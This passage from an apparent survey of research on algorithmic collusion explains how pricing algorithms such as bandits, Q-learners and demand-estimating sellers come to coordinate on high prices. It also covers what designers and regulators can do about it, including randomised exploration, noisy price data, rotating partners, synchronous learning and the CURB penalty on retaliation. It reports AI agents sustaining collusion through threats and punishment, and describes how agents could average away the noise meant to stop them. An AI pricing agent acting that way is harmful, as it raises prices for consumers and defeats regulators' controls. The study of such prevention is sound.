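Some standard bandit algorithms explore without using chance. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each price's average payoff and choose the price with the highest total. The bonus for a price shrinks as the seller tries that price more often. Two identical copies that start together make the same choice in every round, so they only receive the payoffs for matching prices, 0.7 and 0.3. Once they have tried both prices, they always end up colluding. Breaking ties at random in the opening rounds delays collusion but does not prevent it if the bonus is a reasonable size.

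Making the copies slightly different does not reliably prevent collusion either. Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 games with randomly drawn payoffs in which the two sellers had different exploration bonuses, and 41.3 per cent ended in collusion. When they gave both sellers the same bonus but let one start up to 99 rounds earlier, 37.7 per cent did. The length of the head start made little difference. A tiny change in the payoffs or the bonuses often flipped the outcome, so a designer could not easily tell in advance which pairs were safe.

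Profits in these games had no noise. In the full paper by Hansen and colleagues, long-run prices depend on how much a price experiment reveals relative to the random variation in demand. Prices end up above the competitive level, and can reach the monopoly price, if the experiment reveals a lot, but they are competitive if it reveals little. A likely reason is that noise gives the two programs different histories, which makes their choices diverge.

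Other algorithms choose at random only at first. The simplest picks prices at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to whichever price did better. Two of these can collude if their random choices happened to match often enough. Douglas and colleagues derive an approximation for the two-price game in which the chance of this is at most about 1 per cent after 50 rounds of exploration and keeps falling exponentially with more rounds.

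If exploration fades gradually instead, more of it does not always help prevent collusion. Early on, both sellers choose almost at random and learn to prefer the low price. As they explore less, they price low together more often, and the average for the low price falls towards 0.3. They rarely retry the high price, so its average barely changes. When exploration fades slowly, the rival has typically priced high in about a quarter of the rounds in which a seller did, so that average is about 0.7 / 4, or 0.18. The low price keeps the higher average, and the two-price game usually ends in competition. But if both sellers earned only 0.1 when they priced low together, the average for the low price would eventually drop below 0.18, and both would switch to the high price at about the same time, so early competition would lead to collusion.

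Persistently random learners never let the probability of any price fall below some minimum. The usual example is a learner with a fixed exploration rate ε. Douglas and colleagues prove that two such learners never collude in the long run. They check each of the four combinations of preferences. Suppose ε is 0.1 and both sellers currently prefer the high price, so each charges it 95 per cent of the time. If this continued, the average payoff from the high price would approach 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and from the low price 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.965. Eventually at least one seller would switch to preferring the low price. The low price also does better in the other three combinations, so the only combination that can last is the one in which both sellers prefer the low price.

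A more general version of the theorem covers all persistently random learners whose choice probabilities converge. Without that condition, the sellers' choices can become correlated because their probabilities change together. Suppose both sellers price high with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.01 in odd ones. Every choice is random, and the two sellers draw independently, yet the high price would earn 0.69 on average and the low price 0.31. Douglas and colleagues give a milder example in which sellers are misled under some payoffs, though not those of the two-price game. Randomization would fail even more simply if two copies of a program started their random number generators from the same seed, since they would make identical "random" choices.

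### When a little exploration is not enough

Considering each combination of prices separately also misses the correlation that arises when both sellers keep switching between high and low prices at about the same time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) find this behaviour, which they call spontaneous coupling, in Q-learners that have no memory of past prices and never stop exploring.

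The cycle starts with both programs estimating that the high price earns more. Occasionally one of them tries the low price and earns 1, so its estimate for the low price rises until it switches. The other program now earns nothing at the high price and soon switches too. With both pricing low, their estimates for the low price fall quickly, because they charge it in nearly every round. They rarely test the high price, so their estimates for it still reflect the rounds when both charged it. Before long the high price has the higher estimate again, and both return to it. Neither program learns how little the high price earns against a rival that prices low, because the rival doesn't stay low for long.

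The exploration rate needed to rule this out depends on the payoffs. Banchio and Mantegazza analyse a version of the game that is the two-price game in different units, and their formula gives a threshold of about 35 per cent. At or above that rate, the programs always end up preferring the low price, but below it they can also settle into the cycle, depending on their initial estimates. The equations imply that programs in the cycle prefer the high price about 95 per cent of the time at an exploration rate of 10 per cent, and still about 73 per cent of the time at 30 per cent. If joint high prices earned 0.9 each and joint low prices 0.1, the threshold would be about 67 per cent. Studies of Q-learning usually set the exploration rate at 10 per cent or less.

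The formula assumes that both programs start with the same estimates, but the researchers find similar behaviour without this assumption. Their results conflict with those of Douglas and colleagues partly because the programs learn differently. The bandits in Douglas and colleagues' study average over all past rounds, so each new round counts for less, whereas these Q-learners have a constant learning rate and keep reacting strongly to recent rounds. The cycles disappear if the programs learn equally fast about both prices, for example by also updating the estimate for the price they did not charge. With ordinary Q-learning, a designer who relies on randomness alone may need far more of it than usual.

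### Sellers that estimate demand

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi study a method closer to ordinary business practice. Their sellers face the linear demand described above, plus random noise. In each round, every seller fits a line to its past sales, calculates the price that would maximise its next-round revenue, and adds a small random perturbation. "Oblivious" sellers include only their own price in the estimate, while "informed" sellers also include their rivals' prices.

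For an oblivious seller, everything depends on how its rival's price has moved with its own. Let r be the amount by which the rival's price tends to be higher when the seller's own price is higher by 1. The seller then thinks that raising its price by 1 loses b − c · r sales. If r is the same for both sellers, they can settle at a price of

a / (2b − c − c · r).

With the numbers used earlier, this is the competitive price of 1.56 if r is 0 and the monopoly price of 2.08 if r is 1. If r is −1, it is 1.25, so the error can also push prices below the competitive level.

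Sellers normally reduce their perturbations over time to avoid losing revenue. Wu and Zeevi prove that average prices then settle, but market conditions don't determine the level. It depends on the paths the two prices happened to take, and a range of end points is possible. In simulations where both sellers reduced their perturbations at the same rate, most runs ended between the competitive and monopoly prices. When one seller explored much more than the other, the results clustered around the competitive price.

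A seller that varies its price far more than the others learns the correct response to their prices, while the others generally keep making mistakes that cost them revenue in every round. Each oblivious seller therefore has a reason to explore more than its rivals. Wu and Zeevi argue that this pushes all of them towards perturbations that never shrink.

Persistent perturbations bring prices to the competitive level. Because the sellers draw them independently, the perturbations drive r to zero in the long run and remove the bias. The proof requires exploration to be strong compared with the effect of ignoring rivals. In 18 simulated markets that missed this condition by a factor of 10 to 100, the sellers' calculated prices still converged to the competitive level.

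The perturbations themselves keep reducing revenue. A seller's revenue is a quadratic function of its own price, so random deviations with variance v around the best price reduce it by b · v per round on average. The table shows average revenue per round in a simulated market with a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.6, where competitive revenue is 3.19.

| Sellers | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
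| Both oblivious, variance 0.20 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Both oblivious, variance 0.05 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| First oblivious (variance 0.10), second informed | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Both informed, shrinking perturbations | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The larger perturbations cost about 6 per cent of revenue and the smaller ones about 1 per cent. Informed sellers avoid this loss because they can separate a rival's influence from their own, and so reach the competitive price even if their perturbations fade. Wu and Zeevi conclude that sellers are better off tracking their rivals' prices, but the informed sellers in this model maximise only the next round's revenue. Calvano and colleagues' programs also observed their rivals' prices and used them to keep prices high. Giving agents this information prevents one kind of mistake but also lets patient agents make threats.

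The perturbations must be unpredictable as well as independent. In one variant, an informed seller knows its oblivious rival's perturbation in advance and adjusts its price accordingly. The two prices then move together again and settle above the competitive level, and the informed seller's revenue rises to 3.41.

### Who would choose a random agent?

An agent that keeps choosing at random serves its user poorly. Designers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned with a different rule for choosing, given what the other agents did. In a stable environment, good algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero. An agent that never stops exploring cannot do this. As Douglas and colleagues point out, a rational user would therefore prefer an algorithm whose randomness fades, and those are the algorithms that sometimes collude.

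If two sellers in the two-price game have learned to prefer the low price but still choose at random 10 per cent of the time, each prices high in 5 per cent of rounds. A seller loses 0.3 each time it does this, or 0.015 per round on average, which it could recover by switching off its own exploration. But when both sellers explore, each earns 0.32 instead of 0.3, because one seller's random high price raises the other's profit. In this game the randomness costs customers money, though it protects them from the greater cost of tacit coordination.

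Competition between users may not lead them to choose enough exploration to prevent collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), each user picks the exploration rate of its Q-learner, anticipating the long-run result. Exploring more than the rival raises profit to some extent, because the agent undercuts more often while the other is cooperating. This incentive weakens collusion but never eliminates it. *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) proves that, in a wider class of games that includes auctions, every equilibrium in the choice of learning parameters involves some collusion if the firms' machines have limited capacity. Wu and Zeevi's more optimistic result is for sellers that estimate demand, and a designer cannot assume it holds for other learners. A platform or regulator that wants persistent randomness would probably have to require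 it.

### Randomising what agents learn from

Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, put randomness into training instead. Han's agents used a small neural network rather than a table. They stored their last 2,000 rounds and learned from 128 of them, picked at random, not just from the latest one. Consecutive rounds tend to be similar, and Han suspected that this similarity helps agents coordinate.

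Two of these agents mostly charged between 1.43 and 1.55 in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The agents did not learn to punish price cuts. After Han forced one agent to cut its price, both returned to their usual prices in the next round.

The role of the random sampling is less clear. When the same networks learned from the latest 128 rounds instead, prices rose only slightly, to just above 1.51, compared with about 1.78 for ordinary Q-learners. Much of the difference may therefore come from the network or from learning in batches. When Han added random sampling to ordinary Q-learning, low prices became more common, but a considerable share of runs still ended with high prices.

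The result was also easy to undo. When the agents stored only the rounds in which they had earned no more than their rival, they quickly settled at a price of 1.79, still without punishments. Pairing a randomly trained agent with an ordinary Q-learner also raised prices in some runs. In one, the randomly trained agent charged 1.59 while the Q-learner cycled between 1.59 and 1.79. The Q-learner had learned to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, so one randomly trained agent was not enough to keep threats out of the market.

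### Partners that can average over the noise

Random choices disrupt collusion based on threats much less than collusion based on synchronised learning. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that permanent punishment and win-stay, lose-shift both remain equilibria at exploration rates well above the usual 10 per cent. These strategies react to a single round, so chance undercuts often trigger punishments by mistake. An agent with a longer memory can avoid most of these mistakes by counting undercuts over several rounds.

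Suppose an agent means to price high but chooses at random between high and low 10 per cent of the time, so it prices low in about 5 rounds out of 100. Its partner could tolerate up to 12 low prices in any 100 rounds and punish it for more. Chance alone would take the agent over this limit in about 1 in 700 sets of 100 rounds. If it undercut in every round, it would exceed the limit by the thirteenth. The agent could add a few deliberate undercuts without being punished, so randomness lowers the pair's profits somewhat, but the threat of punishment still prevents sustained undercutting. More patient agents can count low prices over more rounds.

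This kind of averaging is simple. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers predict a rival's next price from the average of its past prices, which largely cancels out the random perturbations. They use the prediction only to set their own next price, but an agent that plans ahead could use the same average to decide whether to retaliate.

Randomness also has little effect on agents that price high because of a shared default or shared reasoning. If two copies of a program have a high default price and never update it, each would still charge that price 95 per cent of the time at an exploration rate of 10 per cent.

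## Adding noise to what agents see of each other, and changing partners

A seller can punish a rival for undercutting only if it notices the lower price. A designer could therefore add noise to what each agent sees of the others, such as random errors in published prices, without interfering with the agents' own choices. The two-price game gives a rough idea of how much noise is needed.

Suppose an alarm that both sellers hear goes off after an undercut with probability d, and never goes off otherwise. Both sellers price high until they hear it and low forever afterwards. An undercut still gains 0.3, but the permanent punishment, which costs 0.4δ / (1 − δ), now follows only with probability d. Undercutting does not pay if

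d · 0.4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.3.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the punishment costs 7.6, so sellers can deter undercutting by detecting only about 4 per cent of undercuts (d = 0.3 / 7.6). At a discount factor of 0.99, detecting 0.8 per cent is enough. Undercutting repeatedly doesn't help the undercutter, because each undercut brings the same gain and the same risk.

Shorter punishments work only if sellers detect many more of the undercuts. If both sellers return to the high price after ten rounds of punishment, they have to detect about 10 per cent of undercuts. If they return after a single round, they have to detect 79 per cent. As with memory wipes, it takes much less noise to make short punishments ineffective than long ones.

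### False alarms and price wars

Noise can also make it look as if somebody undercut when nobody did. Let f be the probability that the alarm goes off although both sellers priced high. Permanent punishment would then end the high prices sooner or later, so the sellers do better with a punishment of T rounds. Let W be how much more this arrangement is worth, while both price high, than low prices forever. The sellers earn 0.4 more now, carry on next round with probability 1 − f, and otherwise resume after T rounds of low prices:

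W = 0.4 + δ(1 − f)W + f · δ^(T+1) · W.

An undercut raises the chance of punishment from f to d, so it does not pay if δ(d − f)(1 − δ^T)W ≥ 0.3. The table shows the shortest punishment that deters undercutting when the discount factor is 0.95 and the alarm detects half of all undercuts. The last column shows the share of the extra profit from full cooperation that the sellers keep.

| False alarms per round | Rounds of punishment needed | Extra profit kept |
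|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 100% |
| 5% | 2 | 92% |
| 10% | 3 | 79% |
| 20% | 6 | 50% |
| 25% | 20 | 25% |
| Above 26% | None is long enough | 0% |

False alarms thus do more damage than missed undercuts, but they reduce the sellers' profits well before they make coordination impossible.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents the classic model of this problem. Firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls when total output rises or when demand happens to be weak. They hold output down until the price drops below a trigger price. Then they start a price war, producing the competitive amount for a fixed number of rounds before cutting output again. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium these two effects balance.

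No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm can work out that a low price only means weak demand. They go through with the price war anyway, because each firm would have a reason to overproduce if low prices were ignored, and once the war has begun, no firm gains by cutting its output alone. In this model, recurrent price wars help to keep prices high the rest of the time, although economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing and that regulators need not step in. So an auditor who adds noise and then sees prices collapse occasionally can't conclude that the noise has worked.

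### How much noise ends cooperation

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a limit that no scheme of threats can beat. In any equilibrium of the repeated game, a player's average gain from a deviation satisfies

gain ≤ √[δ / (1 − δ) · detectability · payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For the alarm, it is (d − f)² / [f(1 − f)]. Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies from round to round. A threat works by making future payoffs depend on signals, so if payoffs hardly vary, the threat can't deter much.

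If the two sellers always charge the same price and the discount factor is 0.95, the bound implies that they must price low in at least a 0.03 / detectability share of rounds, with later rounds counting for less. An alarm that goes off after 50 per cent of undercuts and 20 per cent of rounds with no undercut has a detectability of 0.56, so the sellers must price low in at least 5 per cent of rounds. If the alarm goes off after 58 per cent of undercuts and 50 per cent of rounds with no undercut, detectability is below 0.03 and the sellers cannot sustain high prices at all.

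The result holds however the signals are distributed, even if a neutral mediator collects them all and tells each player what to do, as a shared software vendor could. But no amount of noise is safe for every level of patience. Cooperation is impossible if detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ. A partial converse shows that if detectability is much larger and everyone sees the same signals, patient players can reach any outcome they all prefer to the competitive one, at least when separate signals track each player's action. A designer who doubles the noise therefore gains little if the agents also become much more patient.

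Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure noise using differential privacy, a concept from computer science that limits how much any one person's entry can affect what a database reveals. Here, the entries are the players' actions. Signals are (ε, γ)-private if, whenever one player changes its action, any event that had probability P then has a probability between e^(−ε) · P − γ and e^ε · P + γ. With γ at zero and ε at 0.01, one player's action can change the chance of anything the others might see by at most about 1 per cent of its value.

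If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the theorem says that in every round, no player could gain more than

η = δ / (1 − δ) · (ε + γ)

by switching to another action. A player's average future payoff also lies between 0 and 1, so a switch that barely changes the signals can cost it at most ε + γ of that average. The factor in front converts this loss into units of the current round. At a discount factor of 0.95 the factor is 19. Undercutting gains 0.3 in the two-price game, so if ε + γ is below about 0.016, the sellers can't both price high for certain, and as it shrinks further, the probability of a high price has to fall towards zero.

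Two sellers will rarely see so little of each other, because profits are signals too. A seller that prices high and earns nothing knows that its rival undercut, however noisy the published prices are. In a large market, each seller has little effect on anyone else's profit, and moderate noise may be enough. Pai and colleagues use a standard result on normally distributed noise. If one player can change a published figure by at most s, the noise needs a standard deviation of

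σ = (s / ε) · √ln(1.25 / γ).

Suppose prices lie between 0 and 1 and sellers see only a noisy average price. With n sellers, s is 1/n. If ε and γ are both set to 0.005, η falls to 0.19 and the noise needs a standard deviation of about 470/n. That is 235 for two sellers, which would make the published average worthless, but 0.047 for 10,000 sellers, which would leave it useful. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for groups in which noise affects each player independently. Cooperation is impossible if the information that signals can carry, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate.

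Modest noise can also become a serious obstacle to coordination when agents act frequently. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. The firms receive noisy information about the price, which arrives continuously, without sudden events, and depends only on their total output. As the time between their decisions shrinks towards zero, the highest profit they can sustain falls to the competitive level.

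Faster reactions help a cartel that can observe everything, but when the news is noisy, shorter rounds leave the firms less evidence each time they decide whether to start a price war. They start so many by mistake that the losses cancel the whole benefit of colluding. The firms would do better to pool the evidence from several rounds, but they can't commit to waiting. After a bad first round, each firm can expect the other to bear part of the cost of preventing a price war, so each overproduces from the start. Payments between the firms don't make collusion work either, because the price doesn't show who overproduced. Profits from collusion are highest at some intermediate interval between decisions, so a designer who speeds up a slow market may at first make collusion more profitable.

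Firms can undo these conditions if they can gather better data. The producers of lysine, an amino acid, tried to hold a target price and failed. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. The producers now had monthly figures for each company instead of one price that kept moving.

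The alarm in the earlier examples also made coordination easier because both sellers received the same signal. If each seller sees its own noisy signal, one may start punishing while the other has noticed nothing. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. When private signals are independent, the only such equilibrium in games like the two-price game is for both sellers to price low in every round. Agents whose strategies suit one particular discount factor may still coordinate, but the result gives a designer a reason to draw a separate error for each agent instead of showing them all the same noisy figure.

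### When less information helps a cartel

More information can also let an agent see when cheating would be most profitable. Suppose the gain from undercutting in the two-price game is 0.1 in half the rounds and 0.5 in the others, and a punishment lasts one round. At a discount factor of 0.95, the punishment costs 0.38. Sellers that can't tell the rounds apart compare this with the average gain of 0.3 and don't undercut. If they can tell the rounds apart, they undercut whenever the gain is 0.5.

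*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that better information can hurt a cartel more than it helps. It helps the cartel detect cheating and adjust prices to demand, but it also helps each member choose when and how to cheat. In the paper's main model, each firm agrees to stay out of the others' home markets. The cartel has little use for detailed data because entry is easy to detect and a firm can price well at home without knowing about demand abroad. But a member that knows the state of a foreign market can invade it at the best time and price. The cartel can therefore survive with less patient members when firms observe each other's prices and sales less precisely.

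Some real cartels hid data from their own members. In the isostatic graphite cartel, firms passed round a calculator and each secretly added its sales, so they saw only the total. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding ring whose members kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers when they were worried about defection. A loser that did not know the bid could not be sure of undercutting it.

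A shared pricing program could hide information in the same way. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that observes demand or costs and raises the firms' collusive profit by telling them only part of what it knows. *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion* (Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar) finds that as signals about customers' preferences become more precise, collusion first becomes easier to sustain and then harder. Adding a little noise to very precise signals could therefore help the firms collude.

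These results depend on the market. If everyone sees the same signals and responds only to them, better information can't hurt a cartel, because its members could always agree to ignore the extra detail. Sugaya and Wolitzky also cite their own result that full transparency is best for a cartel in standard models with linear demand, whether firms choose quantities or set prices for differentiated products. In markets like those, noise should, if anything, make collusion harder.

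### Learning programs in noisy markets

Green and Porter thought their trigger-price scheme was so complex that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to set it up. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, put pairs of Q-learners into a version of the same market to see what they would learn without such an agreement. Each learner chose among 15 output levels and saw only the previous round's price, which equalled demand minus total output. Demand was 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each firm would produce 100 units under competition and 75 under full collusion.

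The programs reached a collusion index of 0.76. Random demand lowers the index somewhat even when the programs see each other's output, and showing them only the price changes how they learn even when demand is fixed. The researchers therefore ran all four combinations of fixed or random demand and visible or hidden output.

| | Fixed demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Programs see each other's output | 0.84 | 0.80 |
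| Programs see only the price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

After correcting for both effects, they attribute a fall of about 9 points out of 100 to noise in what the programs could infer. When demand took five values between 250 and 350, the same calculation gives a fall of about 18 points, but the index was still 0.72.

These programs raised their output more the lower the last price had been, but by little enough that the price recovered a bit each round. The response therefore faded by itself, even though a program with one round of memory can't count the rounds of a price war. The programs reacted to weak demand as well as to a forced increase in a rival's output. With the larger demand shocks, they learned to ignore small price drops and respond only to big ones. As with the earlier experiments, it is debatable whether such responses are real threats.

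The noise also did little to hide changes in output. If both programs produce 75 units, the price can only be 140 or 160, so almost any change in one program's output leads to a price that demand alone could not have produced. The experiment shows that learning programs can cope with some uncertainty about each other, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle the smooth, heavy noise that the impossibility results require.

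Niuniu Zhang proposes that regulators add this smoother kind of noise to the pooled market data that pricing software uses. If a rival charges $5, the software might receive $4.80 or $5.20. Regulators would decide how far legitimate profits and consumer welfare may fluctuate, then choose the highest level of noise that keeps both within those limits. They could adjust the level as the market changed.

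This procedure bases the amount of noise on what honest sellers can tolerate, which may not be enough to stop patient sellers from coordinating. They can average the noise out, as they can with random choices. If daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20 cents, a 25-day average is accurate to about 4 cents and would reveal a lasting price cut of 10 cents. Sellers may also learn rivals' prices from other sources, such as a sign across the street. The proposal looks more promising in markets with many sellers and one main source of data, such as some rental markets. The noise would not affect programs that reach high prices without looking at rivals' prices.

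### Changing partners

Even a detected undercut goes unpunished if the agents never meet again. Suppose n sellers form new pairs at random in every round of the two-price game. They recognise one another, and each prices low forever against anyone who has undercut it. A seller that undercuts gains 0.3, but it meets the seller it undercut in only one round out of n − 1 on average. At a discount factor of 0.95, the expected loss from this punishment is 7.6 / (n − 1), so it deters undercutting in groups of up to 26.

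Hiding the sellers' identities does not necessarily remove this threat. Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994), whose work *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) summarises, showed that small communities can cooperate without any information about anyone's past. An agent that meets a low price starts pricing low against everybody. Its next partners do the same, and low prices spread through the population until they reach the agent that first priced low.

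In a group of 100, the number of sellers pricing low roughly doubles each round at first. If the spread follows its average path, more than 90 sellers price low after seven further rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, the original undercutter gains about 1.3 in total while it still meets sellers that price high, and then loses about 5.5. Collective punishment can therefore deter undercutting in a group much too large for personal punishment. It also requires sellers to be willing to pass the low price on. Doing so earns a seller 0.3 at once but speeds up a collapse that later hurts that seller too.

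A single mistake can start the same collapse, so contagion is a poor basis for coordination among agents that explore at random. Ellison showed that cooperation can survive a small amount of noise if all agents occasionally start afresh in response to a common random signal. A designer who relies on anonymous partners should therefore avoid giving the agents such a signal.

Contagion fails in very large populations, where an agent will almost never meet anyone its victim has affected. Cooperation then requires records of what a partner did in the past. In Pei's model, agents can erase entries from their own records. An agent can always keep its current standing by deleting the latest entry, so its prospects never get worse. It therefore cooperates only when doing so noticeably improves its prospects. This can happen only a limited number of times, so agents that stay in the population long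 enough almost never cooperate. Cooperation is even harder to sustain in the two-price game, because a seller earns 0.3 less by pricing high, whatever its partner does. Pei proves that in such games, no cooperation survives small private shocks to payoffs, however long the agents stay.

### Trained programs among strangers

Learning programs have a more basic problem with new partners, because what they learned may work only with the old ones. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) compared how programs behaved with their training partners and with unfamiliar ones. Programs that had learned to collude in training had overfitted to their partners' strategies, and their collusion broke down with unfamiliar partners.

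The researchers then allowed the programs to see only their own past price. For some settings, collusion now carried over to new rivals, because the programs had to learn simpler patterns that were less specific to one partner. Courthoud tested the same restriction as a way to prevent retaliation. Combining it with frequent changes of partner could be less effective at preventing collusion than changing partners alone.

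If programs keep learning, the effect of a new partner also wears off, as it did in the original pricing experiment. In the noisy market of Calzolari and colleagues, changing partners lowered the index from 0.75 to about 0.40, but it rose back above 0.60 within a few thousand rounds, even with exploration switched off. A designer would have to change partners more often than that to keep programs like these from coordinating.

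Users who expect their programs to face unfamiliar opponents might also choose different programs. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting 1,000 programs by how well they colluded with their partners and how well they resisted exploitation by a rival. They then had programs that had not trained together play each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Each user could choose a type of program and how fast it adapted.

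When both sellers had costs of 1, collusion was a rational choice. One equilibrium between the users led to an index of about 0.7, and another, in which they randomised between types, led to about 0.5. Shorter interactions and more pessimistic starting estimates reduced collusion. When one seller's costs were 1 and the other's 0.8, collusion did not last, because the seller with lower costs did best with programs that had learned to price competitively. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 0.76 with even more unequal costs in the original experiment, but both sellers there had to use the same algorithm with the same settings.

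So mixing agents with different costs or goals may do more than rotating similar ones. Rotation also does little if the new partners have already trained together, or if they are untrained but start with identical random strategies. Luo and colleagues found that in both cases the index could exceed 0.8 with little or no further learning.

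## Changing the reward and the learning rule

A designer could set the discount factor to zero, so that each agent maximises only its profit in the current round. Threats of future punishment then have no effect, and lowering the discount factor removed most of the collusion in the original pricing experiment. But short-sighted learners can still reach high prices, depending on what they learn from each round.

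### Learning from prices that nobody charged

An ordinary Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, call this asynchronous learning. They compare it with synchronous learning, in which a program also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and updates all its estimates.

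Suppose two short-sighted sellers in the two-price game both estimate that the high price earns 0.7 and the low price 0.5. If they learn asynchronously, both price high and earn 0.7. This matches their estimate for the high price, and they learn nothing about the low one, so they price high forever. If they learn synchronously, each also calculates that it would have earned 1 by pricing low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the low price rises to 0.55 after one round and passes 0.7 after five. Both then price low and have no reason to go back.

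Asker and colleagues simulated two sellers of an identical product that costs 2 to supply. Buyers go to the cheaper seller and pay at most 10, so the monopoly price is 10. The sellers' pricing programs never chose prices at random and explored only because their starting estimates were inflated. The table shows the median price across 100 runs. In the second row, the programs also remembered the previous round's prices.

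| Discount factor | Asynchronous | Synchronous | Highest competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.34 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 6.25 | 2.51 |

In one of the asynchronous runs with a discount factor of zero, both programs settled at a price of 8.89, where each earned about 3.45. Either could have earned almost 6.8 by charging 0.10 less. Each program underestimated what it would earn at that lower price because its estimate came from earlier rounds, mostly ones in which the rival had charged even less. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls this kind of outcome naive collusion because prices stay high without punishment.

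Asker and colleagues prove that if short-sighted programs learn synchronously and their prices settle, the outcome is competitive. This holds under various kinds of demand and even if the programs remember past prices. Programs that learn asynchronously can settle at any available price, depending on their starting estimates.

Having more sellers also lowered prices. With three asynchronous sellers the median fell to 2.84, and with ten almost every run was competitive. Random exploration helped less. Even when the programs explored for 10,000 rounds, at a rate that never fell below about 40 per cent, the median price was 4.15.

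Full synchronous learning requires the rival's price and knowledge of how demand responds to prices, which real sellers often lack. But much less information can be enough. Another version relied only on the fact that a lower price never reduces sales. If a seller sells one unit at 6, it would have sold at least one at 5, and if it sells nothing at 6, it would have sold nothing at 7. With this rule and a discount factor of zero, prices settled between 2.03 and 3.84.

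When programs are set to weigh future profits, synchronous learning lowers prices but leaves them well above the competitive level. A program can calculate what undercutting would have earned this round, but not how its rival would have responded in later rounds. It has to use old estimates of that response, which can make undercutting look unprofitable, as a threat of retaliation would.

But threats account for only a small part of the high prices in these simulations. Asynchronous programs that remembered the last round but ignored the future had a median price of 8.75, compared with 10 for patient ones. A designer who wants competitive prices from such learners should therefore change both the discount factor and the learning rule. Sellers have little reason to change the learning rule themselves. Asker and colleagues find that when programs ignore the future, a seller never loses by choosing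 asynchronous learning, whatever its rival uses, and both sellers gain if both choose it.

### Penalising retaliation

If agents have to be patient for other reasons, a designer can penalise retaliation directly. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection), which reduces an agent's reward if the agent behaves differently after its rival has undercut.

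CURB first divides the rival's past actions into cooperation and defection. In the theory, any departure from the cooperative path is a defection. Programs can't observe that path while learning, so the experiments used a simpler rule, under which a price was a defection if it was below the median of the rival's recent prices.

The next step compares what the agent did right after a defection with what it did right after cooperation. CURB measures the difference by the total variation distance,

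TV = ½ · Σ |P(a after defection) − P(a after cooperation)|,

where the sum runs over all the agent's actions a. The distance is 0 if the agent responds in the same way to both and 1 if its responses never overlap. Suppose a seller in the two-price game prices high 90 per cent of the time after its rival prices high, but only 20 per cent of the time after an undercut. The probabilities of both prices then differ by 0.7, so the distance is 0.7. The agent learns from the reduced reward

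profit − λ · TV,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.2, this seller loses 0.14 in every round.

Two sellers that always price high, whatever the other does, would not be penalized, so CURB also gives the programs made-up experiences. In the experiments, each program received five of these every 100 rounds. In each experience, the program undercut its rivals, they kept cooperating, and it earned the profit that the market model predicts. Like synchronous learning, this raises the program's estimate for undercutting and requires a model of the market.

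In the market used by Calvano and colleagues, the index was 0.88 without CURB and about 0.003 with CURB at a penalty strength of 0.2. A strength of 0.05 made little difference, and 0.1 reduced collusion only partly. The full reduction required both parts of the method. At a strength of 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion somewhat, and the made-up experiences alone barely changed it.

With three sellers, a penalty strength of 0.2 was no longer enough, but 0.5 brought the index close to zero. A strength of 0.5 also eliminated collusion when firms chose quantities instead of prices, and it worked better there than letting the firms see only a noisy market price. When small neural networks (deep Q-networks) replaced the tables of estimates, every penalty tested reduced collusion substantially.

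### What the proof covers

The paper also derives a penalty strength above which punishment should no longer be worthwhile. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in a single round, and Δ the total discounted loss that a punishment causes. To cause that loss, the punisher has to change its behaviour by a total variation distance of at least

ε* = (1 − δ) · Δ / R.

In the two-price game, R is 1 and permanent punishment takes away 0.4 per round, so Δ is 0.4 / (1 − δ) and ε* is 0.4.

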